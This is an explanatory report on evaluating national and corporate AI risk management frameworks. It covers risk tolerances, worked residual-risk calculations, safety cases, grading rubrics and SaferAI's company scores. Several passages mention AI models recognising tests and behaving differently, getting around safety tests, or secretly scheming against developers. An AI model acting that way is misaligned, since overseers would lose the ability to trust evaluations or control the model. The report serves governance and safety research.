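# How national and corporate AI risk management frameworks are evaluated for adequacy

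## What are AI risk management frameworks, and what would make one adequate?

An AI risk management framework is a written plan for finding the ways an AI system could cause harm, judging how serious each one is, and keeping the risk at a level that someone has decided to accept. Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, write frameworks for their own models. Governments write them for whole countries, and standards bodies publish technical documents that both can use. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes company frameworks as outlines of how a developer intends to keep risk to "an acceptable level". Much of the argument about adequacy is over who decides what level is acceptable and how an outsider could tell whether a company has achieved it.

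### The risk management cycle

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than 100 experts, divides risk management into four connected activities: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, mitigating them (many risk managers say "treating"), and governing the whole process. These activities would fit together when, for example, a company is about to release a model that writes software very well, and the same skill might help an attacker write malicious code.

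The company's staff begin with threat modelling, which means identifying who might do harm and how. One attacker might be a petty criminal who wants to lock a hospital's files and demand a ransom but cannot program. Another might be a professional gang that already writes such software and wants to write it faster. Staff need to consider the two separately because the model would make the criminal a new threat but would only make the gang more productive. They can also consult security specialists or pay outsiders to report weaknesses.

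In the next step, analysis, staff set the model hacking tasks and ask a "red team", a group that plays the attacker, to try to get it to produce working malware. They compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company has said it will require stronger safeguards or a halt. The test score serves as a key risk indicator, a measurable sign of how large the risk is, but it is imperfect. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently. They also warn that a red team's failure to find a problem does not show that the risk is low.

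If the model crosses the threshold, the company treats the risk. It might train the model to refuse certain requests, filter what users type, check the identity of customers who want the full hacking abilities, and watch for suspicious accounts. Staff then attack the model again with these mitigations switched on. The share of harmful requests that the filter stops is a key control indicator, a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works. The remaining danger is the residual risk. If it is too high, the company can add safeguards, restrict access or hold the model back. If it seems low enough, staff may write a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable in a given use.

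Governance determines who makes these decisions. Someone has to be responsible for the risk, keep the records, and have the authority to stop a release when the sales team wants to go ahead. Bengio and colleagues place governance at the centre of the cycle for this reason. Risk management also continues after release, because the earlier analysis can become wrong if a user finds a way around the filter or a customer connects the model to new tools.

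Many company frameworks contain "if-then commitments", which specify in advance what the company will do if a model shows a certain ability. These commitments differ enough that the same coding model could be treated quite differently depending on who built it. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, OpenAI required safeguards for a model with "High" cybersecurity capabilities, and a halt to further development at "Critical" until safeguards met a specified standard. Meta would not release a model at its own "High" level. Nvidia scored models from one to five and required more senior approval for higher scores, while xAI set its thresholds using public benchmarks.

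### Who writes frameworks

Company frameworks have different names. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Each framework is supposed to restrain the company that wrote it, and that company can revise it.

A national framework comes from a legislature, ministry or public agency and covers many organisations. It may be binding, like the EU's AI Act, or voluntary, like the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Evaluators of a company's framework mainly check whether its safeguards suit the company's own models, but evaluators of a national framework must also check whether regulators have the powers and staff to supervise companies whose methods they did not choose.

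Technical standards set out requirements or procedures in more detail than most laws do, and expert committees within national or international standards bodies usually write them. One example is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a Chinese national standard that the State Administration for Market Regulation issued jointly with the country's standards administration. It contains basic safety requirements for generative AI services and took effect in November 2025. The distinction between technical standards and national frameworks is not always clear. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 gives nationwide guidance on categories of risk and possible countermeasures, but the country's most influential AI standards body released it, as Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*.

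### From a voluntary list to law

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, according to *Published company policies*, an index kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. On 27 October 2023, just before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit, the UK government published "Emerging processes for frontier AI safety", a list of 42 recommended practices in nine categories. It also asked six leading companies to publish their safety policies on the same day. One category, responsible capability scaling, covered plans for managing risk as models become more powerful, and only Anthropic had published such a plan.

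In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit. The text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains eight numbered promises. The companies agreed to assess risks across a model's life, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they would stay below those thresholds. If mitigations could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, they would not develop or deploy it. They also promised to assign responsibility inside the company and to explain what part outsiders play in assessing the framework and whether the company follows it. They were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

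The commitments let companies set their own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments. They also state that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which gives evaluators grounds to criticize a framework that is too vague for such an assessment.

Four more companies joined later, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records, bringing the total to 20. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives their position at the end of 2025:

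| What the signatory had published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| A related document only | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

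Mistral and Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, still had not published full frameworks by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June, urged both to do so.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that never signed the Seoul commitments, published a risk management policy on 3 December 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. With METR's twelve, that makes at least thirteen companies with a public policy, if DeepSeek's summary of its internal policy counts as one. Unusually, the policy's three risk tiers depend on how a model compares with other developers' models. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that a model falls in the lowest tier for a given risk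 if it is less capable in that area than the strongest model whose weights anyone can already download. In the higher tiers, an internal ethics committee must approve any release of the weights.

Legislators have begun to write company frameworks into law. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026), requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a "frontier AI framework". The statute defines this as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). New York and Illinois have passed related laws. In the EU, developers can show that they meet the AI Act's requirements by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by other means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission has been able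 to enforce those requirements since 2 August 2026.

Voluntary promises have continued alongside the laws. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the commitment as a continuation of self-regulation.

### Text, practice and outcomes

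An evaluator can examine the text of a framework, the organisation's practice, or the outcomes in the world. Suppose a company promises to test every coding model for hacking ability before release. An evaluator can judge whether the promise is clear and covers the right dangers just by reading it. To find out whether staff ran the tests on the version that customers received, the evaluator needs evidence from inside the company. The outcomes include whether criminals used the model to attack a hospital, which could happen even if the company did everything it promised.

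The Future of Life Institute's index gives companies separate grades for their published frameworks, the risk assessments they have carried out, and current harms. Meta received a C- for its framework and a D- for current harms. Z.ai, which has no published framework, received a D- for frameworks and a C- for current harms. The comparison suggests that a good grade for a framework is a poor guide to the rest of a company's record. It does not prove that frameworks are useless, because most of them concentrate on rarer and more severe dangers, while the harms grade combines benchmark results with issues such as watermarking, privacy and military use.

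A framework's text is much the easiest of these to study, and most evaluations rely on it. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether companies comply with their frameworks, partly because the frameworks are recent and little information is public. There is even less evidence about outcomes. Catastrophes are rare, so a year without one might reflect good safeguards or just the absence of attempts by competent attackers.

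### Four tests of adequacy

An adequate framework is good enough for some purpose, and evaluators judge adequacy by at least four different tests.

The simplest way to judge a framework is against a list of requirements. In 2023 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored the six companies' policies against the UK government's 42 practices, giving two points where a policy met the practice, one where it might have, and none where it failed. Anthropic came first with 82 percent of the available points and Meta last with 48 percent. A list makes disagreements easy to locate, because anyone can look up an item and dispute its score. But its value depends on how well it is drafted. Every company met the item on conducting research to advance AI safety, so the reviewers suspected that its wording was too broad.

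Another test is whether a company matches the best of its peers. A company can hardly call this standard impossible, because a competitor has already met it. But the best available practice may still be poor, and the standard falls if the leading company drops a promise. The Future of Life Institute tries to avoid these problems by telling its reviewers to grade against absolute standards of performance.

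A stricter evaluator asks whether residual risk stays below a stated limit. This test comes closest to the purpose of a framework, and the Seoul signatories accepted the principle. Applying it requires choosing the limit, which is a question of risk tolerance, and estimating the risk. Bengio and colleagues note that company frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical thresholds found in aviation or nuclear power.

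The broadest test is whether a framework serves several public aims without unacceptable drawbacks. Besides safety, a government may care about scientific research, economic growth or the public's access to useful tools. Liu reports that DeepSeek defends its own policy in similar terms, arguing that downloadable models help research, innovation and society's defences, and that its policy is a way to manage the risks while keeping those benefits.

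A hypothetical company, Larkspur, shows how the results can differ. Larkspur sells a coding model, and its framework passes the checklist because it includes everything in the Seoul text, from thresholds to named executives who can halt a release. Larkspur also matches its peers, since its filter stops 95 percent of attempts to obtain malicious code and no rival does better.

Now suppose the government allows the model to add no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a cyberattack costing over a billion dollars. Larkspur's analysts expect 400 serious attackers a year to try the model. The filter lets through 5 percent of them, or 20 people, and the analysts give each of those a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such an attack. The total is about 20 in 1,000 per year, twenty times the limit. To pass, Larkspur would need a filter that stopped 99.75 percent of attackers, letting through only one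 in 400.

Larkspur could instead withdraw the model from the public and offer it only to 30 vetted security firms, which might bring the risk under the limit. But hospitals and small software companies would then lose a tool for finding security flaws in their own systems. A government weighing all its aims might decide that this loss outweighs the reduction in risk, particularly if attackers could get similar help from a model they can download elsewhere.

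The risk assessment also depends heavily on the chance that an attacker who gets help goes on to cause a disaster, which no laboratory test measures directly. If the true chance were 1 in 20,000, Larkspur's original filter would just meet the limit.

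## How much remaining risk can an adequate framework accept?

In the Larkspur example, a government had already chosen a limit, and the company only had to estimate its risk and compare it with that limit. Real companies rarely have such a limit, and their estimates are much rougher than Larkspur's. To judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, an evaluator needs a way to set the limit and a way to connect it to what staff can measure.

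### From a risk tolerance to a rule for stopping

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that does both. The paper was written for SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, and much of the method comes from aviation and nuclear power.

A company starts by setting a risk tolerance, the level of risk that it commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues prefer to express it as a combination of probability and severity over a period of time, such as less than a given percentage chance of a given amount of economic damage per year. If nobody can quantify the severity, the company can describe the harm in words and limit only its probability. Their example is a maximum 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The company can divide its total tolerance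 among different risks. If it wants its models to excel at coding, it might accept more risk of cyberattacks and less risk from other dangers.

Staff then model how the harm would happen. Nuclear engineers do this with event trees, which trace a starting fault forward to its possible outcomes, and fault trees, which trace a disaster back to the failures that could cause it. For a coding model, staff might divide a ransomware attack into finding a weakness, breaking in, spreading through the network and demanding payment. They would then estimate how likely an attacker is to complete each step with and without the model's help.

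Once staff know which abilities matter, they choose key risk indicators to track them. Campos and colleagues want each indicator to have a clear meaning in terms of harm, which ordinary benchmark scores lack. For example, a company could ask experts which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. The experts would use the Delphi method, in which they make separate estimates, discuss their reasons and then revise their estimates.

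The company pairs each risk indicator with a key control indicator. Once it sets a risk tolerance and a capability level, it can use the risk model to work out how strong the safeguards must be. In a fictional example from the paper, a model that scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, needs "level 3" security against theft. This security should keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1 percent per year. Other control indicators might measure how often users get around a model's refusals.

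If the company cannot reach the required level of control, it must stop development until it can. Campos and colleagues recommend setting the risk tolerance and thresholds before the final training run, partly because a company facing a release date will be tempted to compromise. They also note that few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so a developer may have to limit the model's capabilities instead.

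### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the tolerance is 0.01 extra catastrophic events per year, or one per century on average, and that a new model without safeguards would add 0.2 per year, or one every five years. If safeguards remove a share *e* of the risk, the residual risk is 0.2 × (1 − *e*). To keep that at or below 0.01, *e* must be at least 1 − 0.01/0.2 = 0.95, so the safeguards must remove at least 95 percent of the risk.

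If the mitigations remove only 80 percent of the risk, the residual risk is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 events per year. That is four times the limit, so the company has to stop until it finds better mitigations.

The result depends heavily on the estimate of the unprotected risk:

| Extra events per year without safeguards | Share of risk that safeguards must remove | Residual risk if they remove 80 percent |
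|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 percent | 0.004 (within the limit) |
| 0.2 | 95 percent | 0.04 (4 times the limit) |
| 2 | 99.5 percent | 0.4 (40 times the limit) |

A company can also meet its target on a control indicator while the total risk stays above the limit. Suppose that 0.15 of the original 0.2 comes from people misusing the company's own service and 0.05 from thieves who steal the model and run it themselves. A filter that meets its target of stopping 95 percent of the misuse cuts the first part to 0.0075 but leaves the second unchanged. The total is then 0.0575, nearly six times the limit.

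### How other industries set the limit

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", without setting a single number for acceptable risk. Regulators usually describe this duty as keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An employer can refuse a further precaution only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses this rule alongside the numerical limits in nuclear power and aviation.

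Regulators can combine ALARP with outer limits. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable" (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). Between those figures, the operator has to keep making improvements until the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This is stricter than a risk tolerance alone. A company that barely met the 0.01 limit in the worked example could stop there under the method of Campos and colleagues, but under ALARP it would still have to add a cheap identity check that halved the remaining risk.

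American nuclear law separates a legal minimum from a numerical target. The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has never defined that phrase numerically, and it generally presumes that a plant which follows its regulations provides adequate protection. A federal appeals court held in 1987 that the Commission may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, though it may weigh the cost of improvements beyond that. Under the numerical safety goals the Commission adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of sudden accidental death that an average person living nearby already faces, and there is a matching goal for cancer. The goals guide the Commission's rules, but a plant can keep its licence without proving that it meets them.

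The best-known figure for acceptable risk comes from aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to once per 114,155 years of continuous flight.

AI regulators could borrow from these systems the rule that a public authority sets the limit and the operator has to show that it complies. The American distinction between a minimum set without regard to cost and a goal that goes further would also make sense for AI, as would the British duty to keep improving.

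Aviation's risk figures are much harder to apply to AI. Aircraft makers can test a part until it breaks and draw on records of millions of flights. They also know what an aircraft is for, whereas users keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model. A model might also find ways around its safety tests, which an aircraft part cannot do.

It is also unclear what an AI risk limit should apply to. Flight hours and years of reactor operation are natural units of exposure, but AI has no obvious equivalent. If ten companies each used the full tolerance of 0.01, the public would face 0.1 extra catastrophes per year, or one per decade. Ziosi and colleagues found a similar problem within companies, which tend to accept or reject risks one at a time and rarely explain how they add those risks up.

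Companies often avoid assessing total risk by considering only marginal risk, the increase over some baseline. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. But Ziosi and colleagues report that AI developers use many different baselines, including human performance, the company's previous model and competitors' models. If each new model adds 0.009 events per year to the risk from the one before, every release meets a limit of 0.01, but ten releases together add 0.09. DeepSeek's new policy, which compares its models with the best ones already available to download, could allow risk to build up in this way if other developers also released stronger models.

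### Should companies state a number?

Most company frameworks rely on capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues made an early case for explicit risk thresholds, arguing that companies should also say how much risk is too much. For example, a company might promise that its model will not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability matters because of the harm it could lead to, so a company that starts from the harm can explain why it set its capability threshold where it did. Koessler and colleagues accepted that risk is harder to measure than capability, so they advised companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. In the long run, they wanted regulators to define the acceptable level of risk because regulators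 have more legitimacy.

Later writers have been more ambitious about measuring risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives six steps for producing quantitative estimates. It points out that a prediction containing a word like "significantly" is hard to prove wrong, so it does little to improve the next prediction. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) suggest setting thresholds with Bayesian networks. These are diagrams of linked probabilities, in which new evidence about one step of an attack changes the estimate for the whole attack.

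Risk thresholds face serious objections. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, grants in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that a risk threshold measures risk directly, but considers it difficult to implement reliably because forecasting harm is complex and uncertain. Ziosi and colleagues point out that some dangers, such as humans losing control of an AI system, have no relevant historical data. They also warn of false precision. Once an analyst has written down 0.04, people can easily forget that the figure could just as well have been 0.4, and readers may compare it with numbers from other fields that rest on far better evidence.

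Attackers also adapt. If a filter blocks one way of getting malicious code, they can try others and share what works. Safeguards that removed 80 percent of the risk at release might remove 50 percent a few months later, which would raise the residual risk in the worked example from 0.04 to 0.1. The company also usually estimates the risk itself. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold.

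The main reply is that companies cannot avoid having a risk tolerance. Campos and colleagues argue that a developer sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, and that most outsiders cannot tell what it is. A company that releases a model with safeguards that remove 80 percent of the risk has accepted the other 20 percent, even if it never wrote down a limit. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues found no developer that had explicitly set the kind of tolerance they recommend. Later that year, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 3 percent for defining its risk tolerance, partly because its framework did not explain what it meant by "severe harm".

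This reply is a good argument for disclosure. If a company says it will accept a 1 percent chance per year of a billion-dollar attack, the public can object that this is too high, which is impossible if the company promises only an "acceptable" level of risk. But the reply doesn't improve the estimates, and a company with a strict limit could still be far above it without knowing. It therefore makes sense to judge the stated limit separately from the evidence that the company meets it. The EU's Code of Practice partly does this by requiring a safety margin for errors in the assessment.

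### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have made the most progress in estimating risk from cyberattacks, where there is at least some data on losses. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine types of attack. To estimate the expected yearly losses from each type, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They then estimated how these factors would change if attackers had unrestricted access to the best AI of late 2025, and found that expected losses rose for seven of the nine types.

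Human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the full set of scenarios, the researchers used a language model prompted to play five different experts. Where the two groups could be compared, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. These differences compound because the estimates are multiplied together, and in some cases the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts'. In the worked example, an error of that size could make safeguards that leave four times the permitted risk look good enough.

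Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which they published so that experts could see precisely where they disagree. That seems a reasonable aim for a first attempt. Some of the human answers were also odd. One expert seemed to overlook the baseline and gave a figure three times lower, and another gave the same estimate no matter how difficult a task the AI could complete.

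In a newer proposal, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate in dollars the harm that could result from the way a company releases its model. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion per year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. (Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were much lower, at $16.6 billion.) They then calculate how much a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview might add, and compare the result with $1 billion, the amount of damage that counts as catastrophic in the California and New York laws. To stay below that amount, a company would need to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what an ordinary public release would give them.

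At that figure, a public release would add roughly $67 billion in expected harm per year. At the two ends of the baseline's interval, the harm would be about $13 billion or $133 billion, and the permitted level of access would be 7.5 percent or 0.75 percent. This range covers only one of the uncertain inputs. The authors chose most of the others themselves, as placeholders for better data, and they compare harm summed over a year with a legal definition that concerns a single incident. Their finding that expected harm from public access exceeds $1 billion is more robust, because it holds across the whole interval. For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too weak to support any number.

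The trigger that Anterola and colleagues recommend for cyber risk does not depend on the dollar figures. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network at all, within a fixed computing budget. Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten. Even this simple measure is uncertain, because two successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from 3 to 56 percent. Their approach is close to that of Koessler and colleagues two years earlier, using a risk estimate to explain why a threshold matters and a capability test to determine when a model has crossed it.

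Indicators can also become outdated quickly. Murray and colleagues took 55 percent as the best score on Cybench in late 2025. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected it because models were scoring about 93 percent, too high to distinguish a dangerous model from a more dangerous one. Models would have exceeded the 60 percent threshold in Campos and colleagues' fictional example in less than a year.

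### Arguing that the risk is acceptable

A company can still argue that its model's risk is acceptable without a reliable estimate of total risk. In a safety case, the company starts with a claim, such as that releasing a coding model will not cause unacceptable harm. It then divides the claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. The standard definition, quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), limits the argument to a particular use in a particular environment, so a change of use calls for a new argument. Operators of nuclear plants and other hazardous sites have written safety cases for decades, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats them as a "north star", a goal that will be hard to reach for AI.

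Safety cases for AI tend to use three kinds of argument. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, for instance because it fails even simplified hacking tasks. If the model is able to cause the harm, the developer can argue that filters, monitoring and restricted access would control it. The hardest argument to make is that a model with the ability and opportunity to cause harm would not try to, because its goals are aligned with its developer's intentions. As models improve, the first argument no longer holds and developers must rely more on the other two.

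These arguments often fail because they leave something out. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines an argument that a model could not cause harm by scheming, or secretly working against its developers, because it lacked stealth and awareness of its own situation. The argument did not prove that every route to harm requires those two abilities, so a reader could have found all the evidence about stealth convincing and still missed the gap. The complete safety case filled it by considering the routes one by one and adding controls.

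The people who write a safety case also usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, about a year after contractors had completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, largely because everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe. AI developers face a similar temptation to assume a model is safe when it has been used inside the company for months without incident.

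Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a detailed argument of this type about misalignment, meaning harmful tendencies that the developer did not intend. It claims that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely", that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist, and that the company has considered enough of the possible threats. Anthropic also lists reasons it might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

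A reader can dispute each of these claims separately, which is an advantage over a bare assurance that the risk is low. But how much risk they permit depends on the probabilities the words stand for. Suppose "very unlikely" could mean anything from 1 to 10 percent, and "somewhat likely" could mean a 50 to 70 percent chance that the safeguards work. The chance of a catastrophe would then be between 0.3 and 5 percent. With a tolerance of 1 percent, the same argument could pass or fail depending on how the reader interpreted those terms.

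## How do researchers score what company frameworks promise?

Few companies state a risk limit that an outsider could check, so most researchers judge frameworks by their wording. They score the text on how well it meets each criterion in a list. The scores depend on who chose the criteria and how strictly the scorers read the text, so they mean little to someone who doesn't know the method.

### The first grading rubric

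In 2024, when only four companies had published frameworks, Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung wrote the first rubric specifically for grading them. Reviewers had already scored company policies against government guidance, but *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* gave them a general set of criteria and a scale. It has seven criteria and 21 more specific indicators:

| Category | Criterion | Indicators |
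|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Difficulty of the commitments, the developer's competence, resources |
| Adherence | Compliance | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Access to resources, autonomy |
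| Assurance | Transparency | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Expert review, audits of implementation |

Effectiveness means the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. Adherence means the company is likely to follow it, and assurance means outsiders can check both.

If a company promises to add a filter once a model passes a certain hacking test, experts grading the promise's credibility would ask why passing the test signals danger, why the filter would reduce it, and whether experiments support either claim. Matching current best practice is not enough for a good grade. Alaga and colleagues point out that an ideal framework might forbid a company to train frontier models until someone could formally verify that they were safe. But graders also assess feasibility, and they mark a company down for promises it has no realistic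 way to keep.

Each criterion receives a grade from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). Graders consider how fully the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the company's effort is in proportion to the stakes.

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to grade company frameworks. The cheapest is a survey of independent experts, preferably more than 20. A Delphi study, in which experts discuss their answers and then revise them, takes longer, and participants may defer to leading experts rather than follow the best arguments. An audit could reveal the most, because auditors would see confidential documents and interview staff, but it would need the company's full cooperation.

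The authors also name six limitations. A company can learn from its grade where its framework is weak, but not what to write instead. Concepts such as robustness are hard to measure, few people have the expertise to judge them, the list of criteria is probably incomplete, and graders may struggle to tell neighbouring grades apart. Finally, the rubric gives every criterion the same weight, although a framework with Fs for credibility and robustness would be poor even with As for everything else. This is partly why the authors advise against a single overall grade.

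For graders who still want a single overall score, the researchers suggest weighting the scores for the three categories and multiplying them together. A serious weakness lowers a product more than an average. A framework that scored 0.1 out of 1 for effectiveness and 1 for both adherence and assurance would average 0.7, but its product would be only 0.1. The weights would not affect the ranking, because they would multiply every company's score by the same amount. To give effectiveness more influence, graders would have to raise its score to a power.

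### Sixty-five criteria and twelve companies

Alaga and colleagues left the grading to others. METR has compared the frameworks of twelve companies without scoring them. SaferAI, the non-profit behind Campos and colleagues' method, began rating companies in October 2024. It scored them out of five, and *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* reports that all of them were far below four, the score that counts as strong.

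SaferAI's researchers then produced a much more detailed assessment. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (December 2025, revised March 2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria. For each of the 780 scores, they give quotations from the framework, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement, in more than 100,000 words altogether.

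The criteria form a checklist based on the method of Campos and colleagues and grouped into four dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Each dimension counts for a quarter of the overall score. Within each dimension, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important.

A criterion can receive 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. Zero means the framework does not mention the matter, 10 means a bare acknowledgement, 50 means decent information with important gaps, and 100 means the highest possible standard. One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more researchers then reviewed every score for consistency between companies, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained.

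The team counted only what companies wrote in their frameworks and ignored model cards and research papers. They argue that a framework is a standing commitment, whereas a paper may describe something the company did once. For example, in 2022 Anthropic researchers described open-ended red teaming, a search for dangers that nobody has yet listed. Anthropic's framework did not mention it, so the company scored zero for looking for unknown risks.

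SaferAI's 2024 ratings counted all public documents, so they are hard to compare with the next round, which had a new rule about which documents counted. In July 2025, the news site Semafor reported that Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind, which had scored twice as high as Meta in October 2024. Some of that change may have come from the new rule.

### How a passage gets its score

One criterion requires that a company define its risk tolerance "at least qualitatively" for every risk. The checklist has two points:

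- The company clearly and explicitly states the most risk it will accept in each area. It could use economic damage for cyberattacks, for example, and deaths for chemical and biological risks.
- The statement may be qualitative, such as a description of a scenario.

Anthropic said in its policy that its safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels", without defining those levels. The scorers gave the policy 25 percent because its capability thresholds implied a rough limit. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. Google DeepMind got 10 percent for referring to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. OpenAI got 50 percent for defining severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Meta got the highest score, 75 percent,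 for listing the outcomes it wanted to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from scams.

There are also two stricter criteria. A company scores well on the first by attaching a probability to its scenarios, and on the second by expressing both probability and severity in numbers. Meta scored 10 percent on the first and 0 on the second, so its average for defining a risk tolerance was 28 percent. Google DeepMind scored 0 on both. Meta's 10 percent was generous, since it was based on the company's hope that its document would encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits.

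Each of these judgments has little effect on the overall score because its weight is small. The qualitative criterion makes up about 2.3 percent of the total, so matching Meta on it would have raised Anthropic's overall score by only about one point.

### The results

Anthropic came first with 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent:

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
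|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 49 | 41 | 26 | 21 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 35 | 38 | 32 | 28 |
| G42 | 24 | 38 | 24 | 17 | 18 |
| Meta | 21 | 15 | 20 | 23 | 27 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 11 | 27 | 22 | 21 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 24 | 28 | 7 | 13 |
| Amazon | 18 | 22 | 23 | 11 | 16 |
| xAI | 16 | 16 | 5 | 22 | 21 |
| Nvidia | 16 | 23 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Magic | 11 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Naver | 10 | 17 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
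| Cohere | 8 | 7 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

The companies scored lowest on promises to look for unknown risks. None scored above 10 percent, and most scored zero. Frameworks usually list a few known dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and describe tests for those. A company could run all of these tests and still miss a danger that isn't on the list. To get full marks, a company would have to commit its own staff and outside experts to an open-ended search before release, and explain why they had enough time, access and expertise. Amazon earned its 10 percent by mentioning that its red teamers provide "early insights into emerging critical capabilities", but it did not commit to a process for finding new kinds of risk.

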